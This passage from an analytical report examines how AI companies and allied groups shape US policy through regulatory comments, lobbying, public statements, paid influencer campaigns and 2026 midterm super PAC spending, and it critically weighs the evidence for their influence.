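Some of this language came from the White House. On January 23, 2025, seven weeks before OpenAI filed, President Trump signed an executive order that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" America's global dominance in AI. OpenAI quoted the order's statement of that policy at the top of its proposals. Google welcomed the same goal in its opening lines, and Anthropic began by supporting the effort to maintain and strengthen "America's dominance". According to TechTarget, the White House had also specifically asked for ways to support that dominance without excessive regulation.

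The White House had set out the problem before the companies wrote their filings, and they fitted their requests to it, so it is hard to tell whether the companies were shaping the government's view of the issue or adopting it. The White House's position may also explain why Anthropic presented testing as a matter of national security, since an administration that wanted less regulation might still listen to a warning about foreign weapons.

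### What matched the Action Plan

In July 2025, the White House published the plan, which had 30 policy goals. *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a Georgetown University student paper by Dinesh, compared the plan with the companies' comments and concluded that the companies had won several favorable provisions.

His best evidence is about permits. Meta had asked for a nationwide permit for data centers under a particular section of the Clean Water Act, and the plan raised the possibility of a permit under the same section. OpenAI had asked to exempt some AI infrastructure from review under the National Environmental Policy Act, and the plan proposed exemptions for data centers. The shared section number suggests that somebody may have read Meta's comment, and is stronger evidence than a general agreement about red tape would be. But officials who wanted to speed up construction could have found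 these tools without help, since they work on permits.

The plan matches the companies' requests less closely on state laws. OpenAI, Google and Amazon had asked for preemption, but the plan proposed steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules. This is weaker than preemption because a state that gives up the money can keep its law, though Dinesh treats it as preemption in practice. OpenAI itself noted in its comment that preemption requires an act of Congress, and the fight over preemption continued.

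Dinesh also credits Meta with the plan's support for open models, which anyone can download and adapt, because he found no other leading AI company that had discussed them. But OpenAI had written that the country needs both open and closed models, and that making open ones available to developers abroad would strengthen America's advantage. Andreessen Horowitz also supported open models. Meta may still have had the most influence.

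On export controls, the plan was a defeat for some companies and a partial success for at least one. Dinesh sees a defeat for the industry, because the plan called for stronger enforcement after Google, OpenAI and Meta had asked for looser rules. But Anthropic had asked for more money for enforcement and for agreements to stop smuggling. OpenAI wanted to let more countries buy American chips freely, but also to keep strict controls on China and possibly extend them.

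Dinesh argues that the similarities cannot be coincidence, because the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consider relevant comments. But that duty applies when an agency makes a binding rule. The Action Plan was a statement of policy, and the White House had only asked for information. Even when the duty applies, an agency can consider a comment without following its advice.

There are other reasons to expect matches. Given 8,755 comments and 30 goals, the plan was unlikely to contain much that nobody had asked for. Companies also tend to ask for what they think they can get. Some requests were for things the government was already doing. Anthropic, for example, had asked it to preserve the AI Safety Institute, a federal body that was already testing models, so the plan's support for testing partly continued existing policy.

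The companies' reactions do not settle the question either. Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its comment, though it still wanted strict export controls and standards for transparency. OpenAI (2025), in another filing that October, welcomed the plan's recognition of AI's importance to the national interest. A company has reason to praise a plan it must operate under, and to tell customers and employees that the White House listens to it. Drafts of the plan from before and after March would be much better evidence, particularly if the water permit appeared only in the later ones.

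### Who gives regulators evidence

Companies might influence regulators through the amount of information they provide, as well as through the way they describe a problem. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner used the term "information capture" for cases where a regulated industry submits so much technical material that officials and rival groups cannot keep up, and the industry gains control of the decision.

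Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in American AI policy. They started with 13,698 comments in 40 dockets from ten federal agencies. A docket is the public file for a proposed rule or request for information. The researchers removed form letters and submissions shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, and kept 2,664 comments. They then extracted the citations with an AI model, which found 81 to 90 percent of the citations that human readers had marked in a test set, depending on the type of citation.

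Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. A business comment of typical length had about four citations. In comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society organizations 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, while businesses relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies make informal arguments and leave the legal ones to their trade associations.

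These results count against the idea that comments alone let the AI industry overwhelm regulators with evidence, but they are weaker evidence against information capture in general. Wagner's concern was volume, and the results compare comments of equal length. If companies write much longer comments, officials could still have more company material to read. The researchers also left out supplementary attachments, which might include long technical reports, although only 165 submissions had more than one attachment. Companies can also describe their own unpublished tests, which may matter a great deal to a regulator, without citing anything.

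Tran and colleagues think businesses are inconsistent when they call for evidence-based policy but cite few sources themselves. The inconsistency is real but could be innocent, because a company that asks the government to gather evidence about AI's risks has not promised to supply that evidence itself.

More than half of the commenters cited their own organization's work at least once, and businesses did so no more often than others. Just 38 commenters, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, made 55 percent of these self-citations. In Anthropic's Action Plan comment, five of the seven footnotes lead to publications by the company or its chief executive. The five footnotes in OpenAI's comment cover two polls of parents, two sets of its own figures and the reminder about Congress. Neither company could have found much independent research on its newest models, but officials would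 still have had little evidence for checking the companies' claims.

The study does not measure whether any of this evidence changed a regulator's mind. Tran and colleagues review research on other federal rules, and the findings are mixed. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that agencies respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. But Alexander Love studied 854 rules issued from 2017 to 2023 and found that roughly two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. He argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect their rules in court.

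### Consultations in three countries

Governments may also pay little attention to the comments they invite. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares AI consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia. In 2024, the US government asked whether developers should release the weights of powerful models, the numbers that let others run them. It received 326 comments, while Australia's consultation received 510 and Colombia's 73.

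Companies sent a minority of the comments. In the United States, individuals sent 74 percent, and firms and trade associations together sent 12 percent. In Australia, firms sent about a quarter of the published comments. In Colombia, academics sent more than half. None of the governments did much to reach people who do not already follow policy. The American notice contained 52 sub-questions, and Colombia gave people just over a week to respond.

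Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was really responsive. Their case is strongest for Colombia, where the ministry published its final AI roadmap six days after the consultation closed and left the draft's structure and content unchanged. In the United States, the agency acknowledged the comments in its report but did not show how they had affected it. The conclusion fits Australia poorly, because the government published a response that linked public concerns to specific measures and set up a temporary expert group after people had asked for specialized oversight.

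A government may use comments without explaining how it used them. But if officials do ignore comments, they presumably ignore many from companies too, and those companies would need another way to reach officials. In Colombia, the government consulted industry leaders, academics and other selected groups before it consulted the public.

### Industry arguments in the news

Researchers often start with journalism when they study those other channels. Birhane and colleagues sorted the 249 instances of regulatory capture in their 100 news articles into 27 mechanisms, ranging from lobbying and political contributions to sponsoring research and ignoring existing laws. They also recorded the arguments people used to justify such conduct. The two most common were that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, and that it is red tape, which appeared in 15. Complaints about inconsistent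 rules, which would include the patchwork argument, appeared in only seven.

These numbers depend on how the researchers chose the articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection they had built of articles about regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around four events, including the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the 2025 AI summit in Paris. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group but only 3 percent of the second, and the red tape argument appeared in 28 percent and 11 percent. The Reuters articles are therefore the better guide to how often lobbying and the red tape argument appear in ordinary news, though they still reflect what Reuters covers more than what companies do.

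The coding also required a lot of judgment. Two people read each article separately, and they initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. For 35 articles, they had none in common. They settled their differences by discussion, which caught some mistakes. One reader had classified a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defense start-up as economic coercion of a government. The team later limited that category to explicit threats and dropped the label.

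The researchers found one of the mechanisms, "government adopting industry framing", most often alongside arguments about competitiveness. The label implies that the framing began with industry, but a news article that shows an official and an executive using the same argument seldom shows who used it first. Framing can also pass from government to industry, as when companies borrowed a president's words in the Action Plan comments.

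On their website, Birhane and colleagues write of "Big AI's control of narrative and regulation", which they did not set out to measure in the paper. The website also describes all 100 articles as coming from around the four events, which is true only of the 75 from Reuters.

Birhane and colleagues build on two earlier studies of less visible channels of industry influence. Gorwa and colleagues used freedom of information requests, and Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed policy experts. Between them, these studies identified lobbying for access, building coalitions, funding, agenda-setting, managing what information officials receive, and influence through academia and the media. They also identified influence through status, in which officials defer to people they admire. Interviews are one of the few ways to study this channel, because filings don't record it. But experts may more readily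 remember cases that fit their existing opinion of the industry.

### Counting lobbyists

American lobbying records are more systematic than news reports or people's memories. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that campaigns for AI regulation, searched them for mentions of AI, data centers and autonomous vehicles. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) reports that 3,570 people lobbied the federal government on these subjects in 2025, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists.

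The report contains three large growth figures, all comparing 2025 with 2022, and each measures something different.

- The number of people who lobbied on AI issues at least once in the year rose by 168 percent, from 1,332 to 3,570.
- The number of pairings between a lobbyist and a client rose by 265 percent, from 1,672 to 6,110. A lobbyist who works for five clients counts five times.
- The number of people who specifically mentioned data centers rose by 497 percent, from 68 to 406. The percentage is so high partly because the starting number was so low.

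Much of this growth probably came from existing lobbyists rather than new ones. The number working on AI issues rose by 2,238, but the total number of federal lobbyists rose by only 1,036, so more than half of the increase must reflect AI's spread into work lobbyists were already doing. A lobbyist who has represented hospitals for 20 years joins the count if she mentions AI in one filing, however little time she spends on it. The search also misses people. Someone who lobbies for a data center may report only that he discussed energy infrastructure.

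Corporations and their trade associations account for 82 percent of the pairings. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. But most of the corporate lobbying came from outside the traditional technology sector, from clients including Walmart, the American Hospital Association and News Corp. These organizations want different things from AI law. A newspaper publisher, for example, may want to be paid for the articles that OpenAI hopes to use for free. Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge in lobbyists "has effectively throttled" federal regulation, but the count cannot establish that because it does not include what the lobbyists asked for.

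Federal lobbying totals cover every subject, so they can overstate what a company spends on lobbying about AI. Dinesh reports that Meta spent $90.9 million between 2020 and August 2025, compared with $2.6 million for OpenAI and $1.4 million for Anthropic, but Meta also lobbies about social media. In 2024, only 11 of the 43 bills on which Meta reported lobbying had AI or a related term in the title, whereas all nine of OpenAI's did. The totals for OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore a better guide to their spending on AI lobbying than Meta's total is to its own.

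### Private meetings

Public comments are good evidence of what a company asked for and when. On March 13, 2025, OpenAI asked for relief from state laws, nine months before Trump signed his order against those laws, so the request came early enough to have influenced the order. A lobbying report doesn't even show whether the lobbyist wanted a bill passed, defeated or amended.

What a company says privately can differ from what it says in public, as OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels in 2022 and 2023 showed. Companies also seek to influence bodies that lobbying records don't cover. Tanglis and O'Grady point to PJM, which runs the wholesale electricity market for all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. Data center owners need PJM's rules to suit them. Their trade association has hired the consulting firm of a former chairman of PJM's federal regulator to represent it there, and none of that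 work has to appear in a lobbying report.

Researchers can sometimes get records of private meetings through freedom of information laws. The American law covers federal agencies but not Congress, so a researcher can use it to request the Commerce Department's notes on a meeting with OpenAI, but not a senator's.

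## What the industry tells the public: statements, advertising and election spending

Few voters read comments filed with federal agencies, so AI executives try to reach them by giving interviews, signing open letters and testifying on camera, and political groups buy advertising. The executives' statements are the easiest to follow because each has a date.

### From extinction to "doomers"

At a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, Altman warned that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He suggested that a new federal agency license the most powerful models and revoke the licenses of developers who broke the rules. On May 30 he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The statement called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics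 and nuclear war". It mostly contains the first of Entman's four elements, the definition of a problem. It defines the problem without identifying who is causing it or what law would help, so a company could sign it without committing itself to any bill.

Altman testified in the Senate again on May 8, 2025. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the hearing, asked how a heavy-handed European system of prior approval would affect America's chances in the AI race, and Altman answered that it "would be disastrous". This did not strictly contradict his 2023 licensing proposal, which covered only the most capable models, because Cruz had asked about something broader, in words that invited the answer. But a license is a kind of prior approval, and Altman did not use the chance to defend licensing. By then Republicans controlled the Senate and the White House, and OpenAI had more competitors. Either change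 could explain the new emphasis.

Later that month, Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and that its developers had "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, later predicted that the technology would automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, according to Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*. Such forecasts may be sincere, but they also help a company raise money, since a product that can replace half of an employer's junior staff is worth a great deal. Angelo contrasts them with a February 2026 study of 6,000 executives, the vast majority of whom had seen little effect from AI on their operations. This finding casts more doubt on Suleyman's timetable than on Amodei's, which runs to 2030.

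In April 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked people to tone down the conversation about AI, telling the *San Francisco Standard* that some of it was "not necessarily responsible". Shortly before, a 20-year-old man had allegedly thrown a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home, and investigators found a manifesto that warned of human extinction. Lehane criticized both the people who promise everyone a beach house and the "doomers", who he said have "a very, very negative and dark view of humanity". He wanted a more calibrated but still fairly positive message, because he thought the industry should do a much better job of explaining why AI will be good for people and their families. In an NBC poll that Angelo cites, 26 percent of voters viewed AI positively and 46 percent negatively.

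Calling people "doomers" treats their forecasts about AI as a personal fault. Lehane's own chief executive had signed the extinction statement three years earlier. Lehane's complaint that people had made extreme predictions that had not come true was more reasonable, though most of the predictions about extinction and jobs were for years that had not yet arrived.

That same month OpenAI published a policy paper on jobs and inequality. The company had not mentioned AI taking jobs in its comment on the Action Plan thirteen months earlier. It was therefore reassuring the public about AI while proposing ways to cope with its effects. The two positions are consistent if OpenAI expects the benefits to be large and unevenly shared.

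On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Their proposal sounds more like the statements of 2023 than those of 2025, but in 2023 Altman wanted a government agency to issue licenses, whereas the new proposal starts with an agreement among companies. Brockman is also one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, which is compatible with the proposal because someone can want developers to restrain themselves and still oppose regulation by state legislatures.

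### Paying other people to say it

In 2026 a marketing agency offered the journalist Taylor Lorenz money to talk about the dangers of Chinese AI, an offer she described in WIRED that May. The client was Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future. Agencies were offering creators, for example, $5,000 for one TikTok video, according to passages of her article reprinted in the newsletter Obsolete. A staff member at SM4, the agency running the campaign, said the aim was to subtly shift public debate by presenting China's progress in AI as a serious risk to Americans' safety and well-being.

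IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describes a two-phase campaign. Creators first posted about family routines or productivity and praised American AI. Agencies then encouraged them to say that China's progress could threaten jobs, data privacy and national security. Suggested scripts had creators make these points while cooking or looking after children. Some creators refused because they disliked the focus on China or did not want to use their home life for political messaging.

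This kind of advertising relies on trust that the sponsor has not earned. People are more skeptical of a claim about China from an investor in American AI companies than from someone whose recipes they have followed for two years. A label would restore some of that skepticism. Creators marked some of the posts as advertisements, but viewers could not always tell who had paid. Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against large technology companies, complained that the agencies had sought out "left-of-center" influencers. If so, the campaign was trying to reach people who would probably distrust the same message from its donors.

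The complaint is about hiding the sponsor, which doesn't make the message false. The United States and China do compete in AI, and IBTimes UK says the American lead has narrowed. It is unknown whether the videos changed anyone's opinion.

The week before Lorenz's article appeared, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an industry watchdog, reported that Build American AI was paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. Leading the Future replied that a vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the relationship. Lorenz and Johnston later connected Build American AI to two X accounts that took opposite sides, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". The "John Doomer" account posted an image of an assault rifle two weeks before the attack on Altman's home. People associated with the super PAC have blamed that attack on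 inflammatory talk about AI, some of which came from an account linked to their own network if Lorenz and Johnston are right.

OpenAI courts influencers too, but under its own name. In the summer of 2026 it took a group of creators to a luxury retreat in New York's Hudson Valley, with beekeeping and farm-to-table dinners. *OpenAI wanted a feel-good influencer trip. It created a ‘comms disaster’ instead* (Sataua, 2026) describes how people online mocked the trip because of AI's environmental and economic harms. OpenAI answered that it had wanted to give the creators practice with its new ChatGPT Work tools, and that such events are standard in the technology industry. Because OpenAI's sponsorship was public, people could criticize the company directly.

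### Advertising for data centers

Build American AI began a campaign about data centers in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas at the end of August 2026. It said the campaign cost millions of dollars but gave no exact figure. Wilkins (2026), in *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads*, quotes the group's explanation that the stakes were too high to let "the loudest and most extreme voices" decide the country's future. The group added that driving investment away would eliminate well-paid jobs, weaken communities and "undermine America's ability to lead".

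The group presents data centers' electricity demand and noise as a question of jobs and national strength, and it portrays opponents as a fringe. But opponents are not a fringe. In an August survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 61 percent of American adults opposed new data centers in their area, a record and up sharply since March. The claim about jobs would need separate evidence for each project, because building a data center takes many more workers than running one.

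Two years earlier, the industry might not have needed the campaign. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, recalls that people then saw data centers as a promising way to spread Silicon Valley's wealth. In November, voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers. The advertising evidently did not reverse the shift in opinion, but nobody can say whether it slowed the shift without comparing places that saw the advertisements with similar places that did not.

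### The research dispute at OpenAI

Companies can also shape what the public hears by choosing which research to publish. WIRED reported in December 2025, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to release work on AI's possible harm to the economy. At least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team faced a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm.

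OpenAI defended the team's work as rigorous. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told employees that a company that puts AI into the world should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them. This aim is reasonable, but it does not answer the complaint, because OpenAI could build solutions and still publish the research.

Accurate studies of how much time workers save would still mislead people if OpenAI held back equally good studies of who loses work. Outsiders can rarely detect this because they do not see the unpublished studies. The evidence that OpenAI withheld research comes from people who left the company or would not give their names, and they may have misread ordinary editorial decisions. OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper shows that the company was willing to discuss inequality, but it does not settle the dispute, because a company can propose remedies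 for a problem without publishing its own measurements of it.

### Does Leading the Future speak for OpenAI?

On June 1, 2026, four weeks after Lorenz's story, OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*. The company said it had not donated to any super PAC, candidate or campaign and had no employee-funded PAC. It said the Brockmans had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI neither directed the group nor knew how it operated. It wrote, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI." It also asked groups not to disguise paid campaigns as spontaneous public movements, a practice known as astroturfing.

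Obsolete collects evidence that the separation is not so clean. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Lehane took part in early conversations about the need for industry-friendly policies, and WIRED reported that he "helped set up" Leading the Future. Lehane told WIRED that he was not involved in its daily operations and had given it no feedback since its launch. Brockman told WIRED that his donations served OpenAI's founding mission. In June the head of Build American AI called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a reporter, but OpenAI denied this.

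Obsolete concludes from this that OpenAI's leaders want "to kill regulations using any means necessary", but the evidence shows only that senior people at OpenAI helped start and fund the group. It includes no instruction from them about any advertisement or bill. An OpenAI employee who writes under the name Roon says the group and the company's policy staff hold opposite views on some issues.

Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. If he is right, the moderate statements OpenAI makes in its own name may influence legislators less than the positions of a group it disowns. OpenAI may benefit from being identified with the group, or it may be unable to prevent it. Teddy Schleifer, a *New York Times* reporter, pointed out that when an executive donates personally, the company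 can take credit for the gift or distance itself from it, whichever is convenient.

### What Anthropic's money may pay for

The conditions on Anthropic's gifts became public in stages. Anthropic (2026) announced the first $20 million on February 12 and described it as support for public education about AI and for safeguards. It complained that "vast resources have flowed to political organizations" on the other side but did not mention a restriction on election spending. Many journalists assumed there was none. The headline of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented the gift as money for candidates.

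A few months later, the news site Transformer asked Anthropic whether the gift complied with a law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. A spokesperson then disclosed that the company had prohibited the use of the money to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. In July, when Anthropic announced the second $20 million, it said the restriction applied to both gifts and also covered state and local elections.

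The restriction may not cover advertisements that praise a politician without telling anyone how to vote. Public First Action ran one saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking viewers to tell him to stand strong for AI safeguards. Tax law also bars a 501(c)(4) from making election work its primary activity, and lawyers usually take this to mean that such work must stay below half of its spending. Anthropic's $40 million counts as non-election spending, so it raises the amount that the group can spend on election work.

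Amodei personally gave $1 million to the group's super PAC network. The company's restriction does not cover his donation, just as OpenAI's policy of not funding super PACs does not cover Brockman's.

Transformer argues that the early confusion helped Public First Action because politicians and donors believed a very rich company would pay for its campaigns. Legislators respond to how much money they think a group has, at least until its financial filings show the actual amount.

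### Two networks

| | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $125 million, according to Koltai | More than $80 million by June 30, by its own account, then another $20 million from Anthropic |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg and Anna Brockman (at least $25 million), Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic ($40 million, restricted) |
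| Super PAC for Democratic voters | Think Big, which received $20 million | Jobs and Democracy, which received $15.4 million directly from the group |
| Super PAC for Republican voters | American Mission, which received $20 million | Defending Our Values, which received $7.9 million directly from the group |

The fundraising figures are less reliable than they look. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Leading the Future and its affiliates claimed in April to have raised more than $140 million. Transformer reports that their filings at about that time showed $50 million in donations. Koltai puts the super PAC's receipts at $125 million by November and its spending at about $52 million, which would leave $73 million, but the whole network reported only $34 million in cash before the election. Unpaid pledges may explain some of the gap. The total for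 Public First Action comes from Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) and is hard to check because the group does not have to disclose its donors.

It is also hard to find out who makes Leading the Future's advertisements. Its two affiliates have paid more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained to the FEC in May that this hides the real consultants and advertisers, but the FEC did not have enough commissioners to rule. Leading the Future has defended its tactics as legal.

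### Advertisements about anything but AI

Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns for and against congressional candidates and found that many of the advertisements never mentioned AI. Public First Action's super PACs, like its rival's, supported or criticized Trump depending on the audience. In Texas, Public First Action funded one advertisement for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and another for the Democrat Colin Allred.

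American Mission's "MAGA warrior" advertisement for Chris Gober came a little closer to discussing AI, praising him for supporting investment in technology to "defeat China" (Texas Tribune, 2026). In Illinois, AI money paid for advertisements about Democrats' votes for the Affordable Care Act (Political Bytes, 2026). Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said that the debate over AI was still at an early stage and would evolve over future elections.

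An ordinary explanation is that super PACs want their candidates to win, so they talk about whatever moves voters, which for much of 2026 was immigration or health care.

### The primary in New York's 12th District

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's law on frontier models and was running for an open seat in Congress. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, The Intercept's analysis (Sledge, 2026), puts the two networks' spending at $50.7 million across all the primaries, including $21.3 million on his. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him, which together is slightly more than Sledge's figure for the race.

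The advertisements against Bores attacked him over the work that Palantir, his former employer, did for Immigration and Customs Enforcement. NBC News notes that Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, supported the group behind them, and that Bores says he left the company over that work. Voters could not have learned from these advertisements that the race had anything to do with AI.

Bores lost in June, finishing second to Micah Lasher. His loss is weak evidence that the spending against him worked, because he had almost twice as much AI money behind him as against him. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a friendlier representative. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, noticed that Leading the Future did not celebrate. "I think they know they were not responsible for it", he said, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on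 the campaign trail* (2026). Bores thought that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

The money may have been aimed at state legislators considering similar bills. A legislator now knows that sponsoring one could bring $8 million in attacks on an unrelated part of her past. Fear of those attacks could stop her even if she considers AI just as dangerous as before. This would change the law without any framing effect, and it would be hard to observe because a bill that nobody introduces leaves no record.

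At least one legislator, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, was not deterred. He had resisted White House pressure to drop a bill on AI transparency, and he campaigned openly against AI super PACs. He won his race for the state Senate the same month.

### The November results

AI groups spent $79 million on the midterms, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026), with $50.2 million meant to help Democrats and $28.8 million to help Republicans. Headlines often gave a total of $250 million, which included $170.5 million in spending by cryptocurrency companies. The biggest defeat of the night was in Ohio's Senate race, where crypto groups spent $64 million, so it should not count as a loss for AI groups.

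*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) covers a narrower list of groups, which spent $72.3 million. Groups that favor light regulation spent $27.9 million of that, and those that favor stronger rules spent $44.4 million. Leading the Future raised more than its opponents but spent less of it on candidates.

Neither side spent much on the races that decided control of Congress. Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy, in which a group supports candidates who will win anyway, to reward their loyalty and improve its own record. The record of the crypto network Fairshake shows how much this strategy inflates a win rate. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White found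 that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored but only 10 of 18 competitive races.

The competitive races are therefore the better test. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, lists twelve that had a result by the morning after the election. AI groups had spent money in nine of them. Most of the amounts below come from White, but the South Carolina figure comes from Stan. Gage describes Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, as allied with Leading the Future.

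| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future network: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 to help Ashley Hinson (R) | Hinson lost |
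| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Marshall lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First network: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost |
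| Colorado 8th District | Public First network: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R). You Can Push Back, which wants stronger rules: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in his primary | Rutinel won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | Ricketts won |

Every candidate on this list backed by Leading the Future or its ally lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. Leading the Future did not respond when The Intercept asked about its spending before the election. In June, when AI donors were getting little for their money in the primaries, Adam Kovacevich of the technology group Chamber of Progress had told Fortune (2026) that it was too early to call any of the strategies a complete success or failure. In October, Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

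Public First's reading is too strong. Democrats won eight of these nine races in a year when they made large gains almost everywhere and took control of Congress. Predicting a Democratic win in every race, without considering AI money, would have given the right result in those eight. Party also explains why Public First's own candidate lost in Alabama. Two smaller groups that want stronger rules, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, opposed eleven candidates, all of whom lost. That record is less impressive given that groups skeptical of AI spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats, by Rouhandeh's count.

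In an exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centers played a major or crucial part in their decision. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), writing for the Center for AI Safety in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, point out that more people named other concerns, including corruption and the cost of living. They call AI's effect on the congressional results unclear, although the Center would have welcomed a clearer answer.

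South Carolina provides the best evidence that the industry's money itself hurt a candidate it supported. Annie Andrews, the Democrat, made the industry's support for her opponent, Graham, a campaign issue by calling her "Data Center Darline". *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Andrews raised the subject again in her victory speech, promising that local people would make decisions for their communities instead of "the billionaires or data center companies". In a survey of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who had help from an AI super PAC. However, Guardrails Alliance paid for the survey, and people often vote for their party's candidate even after telling a pollster that something about the candidate would put them off.

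It is unclear whether Graham's supporters argued for light regulation in their advertisements, so her defeat does not show that voters rejected that argument. Kansas is a better test. In an advertisement there, Alliance for a Better Future promoted AI and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". Marshall lost, but $81,000 buys very little television time in a Senate race, and many Kansans probably never saw the advertisement.

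## Experiments on the public

Critics of the AI industry often say that talk of catastrophe distracts people from the harms AI already causes. If they are right, warnings of extinction help the companies that issue them, even when the warnings are sincere. Researchers can test part of this claim by showing people such warnings and then asking what worries them.

### The distraction claim

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that monitors automated decision-making, has published one of the most forceful versions of this argument. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI executives with the cigarette executives who met at New York's Plaza Hotel in 1953. The cigarette companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, while AI executives, he argues, point to much bigger harms that have not happened.

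In early 2023, politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and false information, and the EU was negotiating its AI Act. Rules on those problems would have cost AI companies money. That March, Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in developing new language models, but none of them paused. In May the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's words and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had written for themselves in the United States. Kayser-Bril writes that within months von der Leyen was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act. He argues that talk of extinction made present harms seem small and developers seem like the only people who could control what they had built.

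He thinks the executives probably noticed that the story worked and kept telling it, so his argument does not depend on a secret plan. But companies were also lobbying directly on the Act, which could explain why it became weaker even if talk of extinction played no part. The contrast with tobacco is also too simple, since AI companies do ask for more evidence when it suits them, as Amodei did over SB 1047.

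Kayser-Bril's evidence is about politicians, but people often make the same claim about the public, which is easier to test.

### Headlines about extinction

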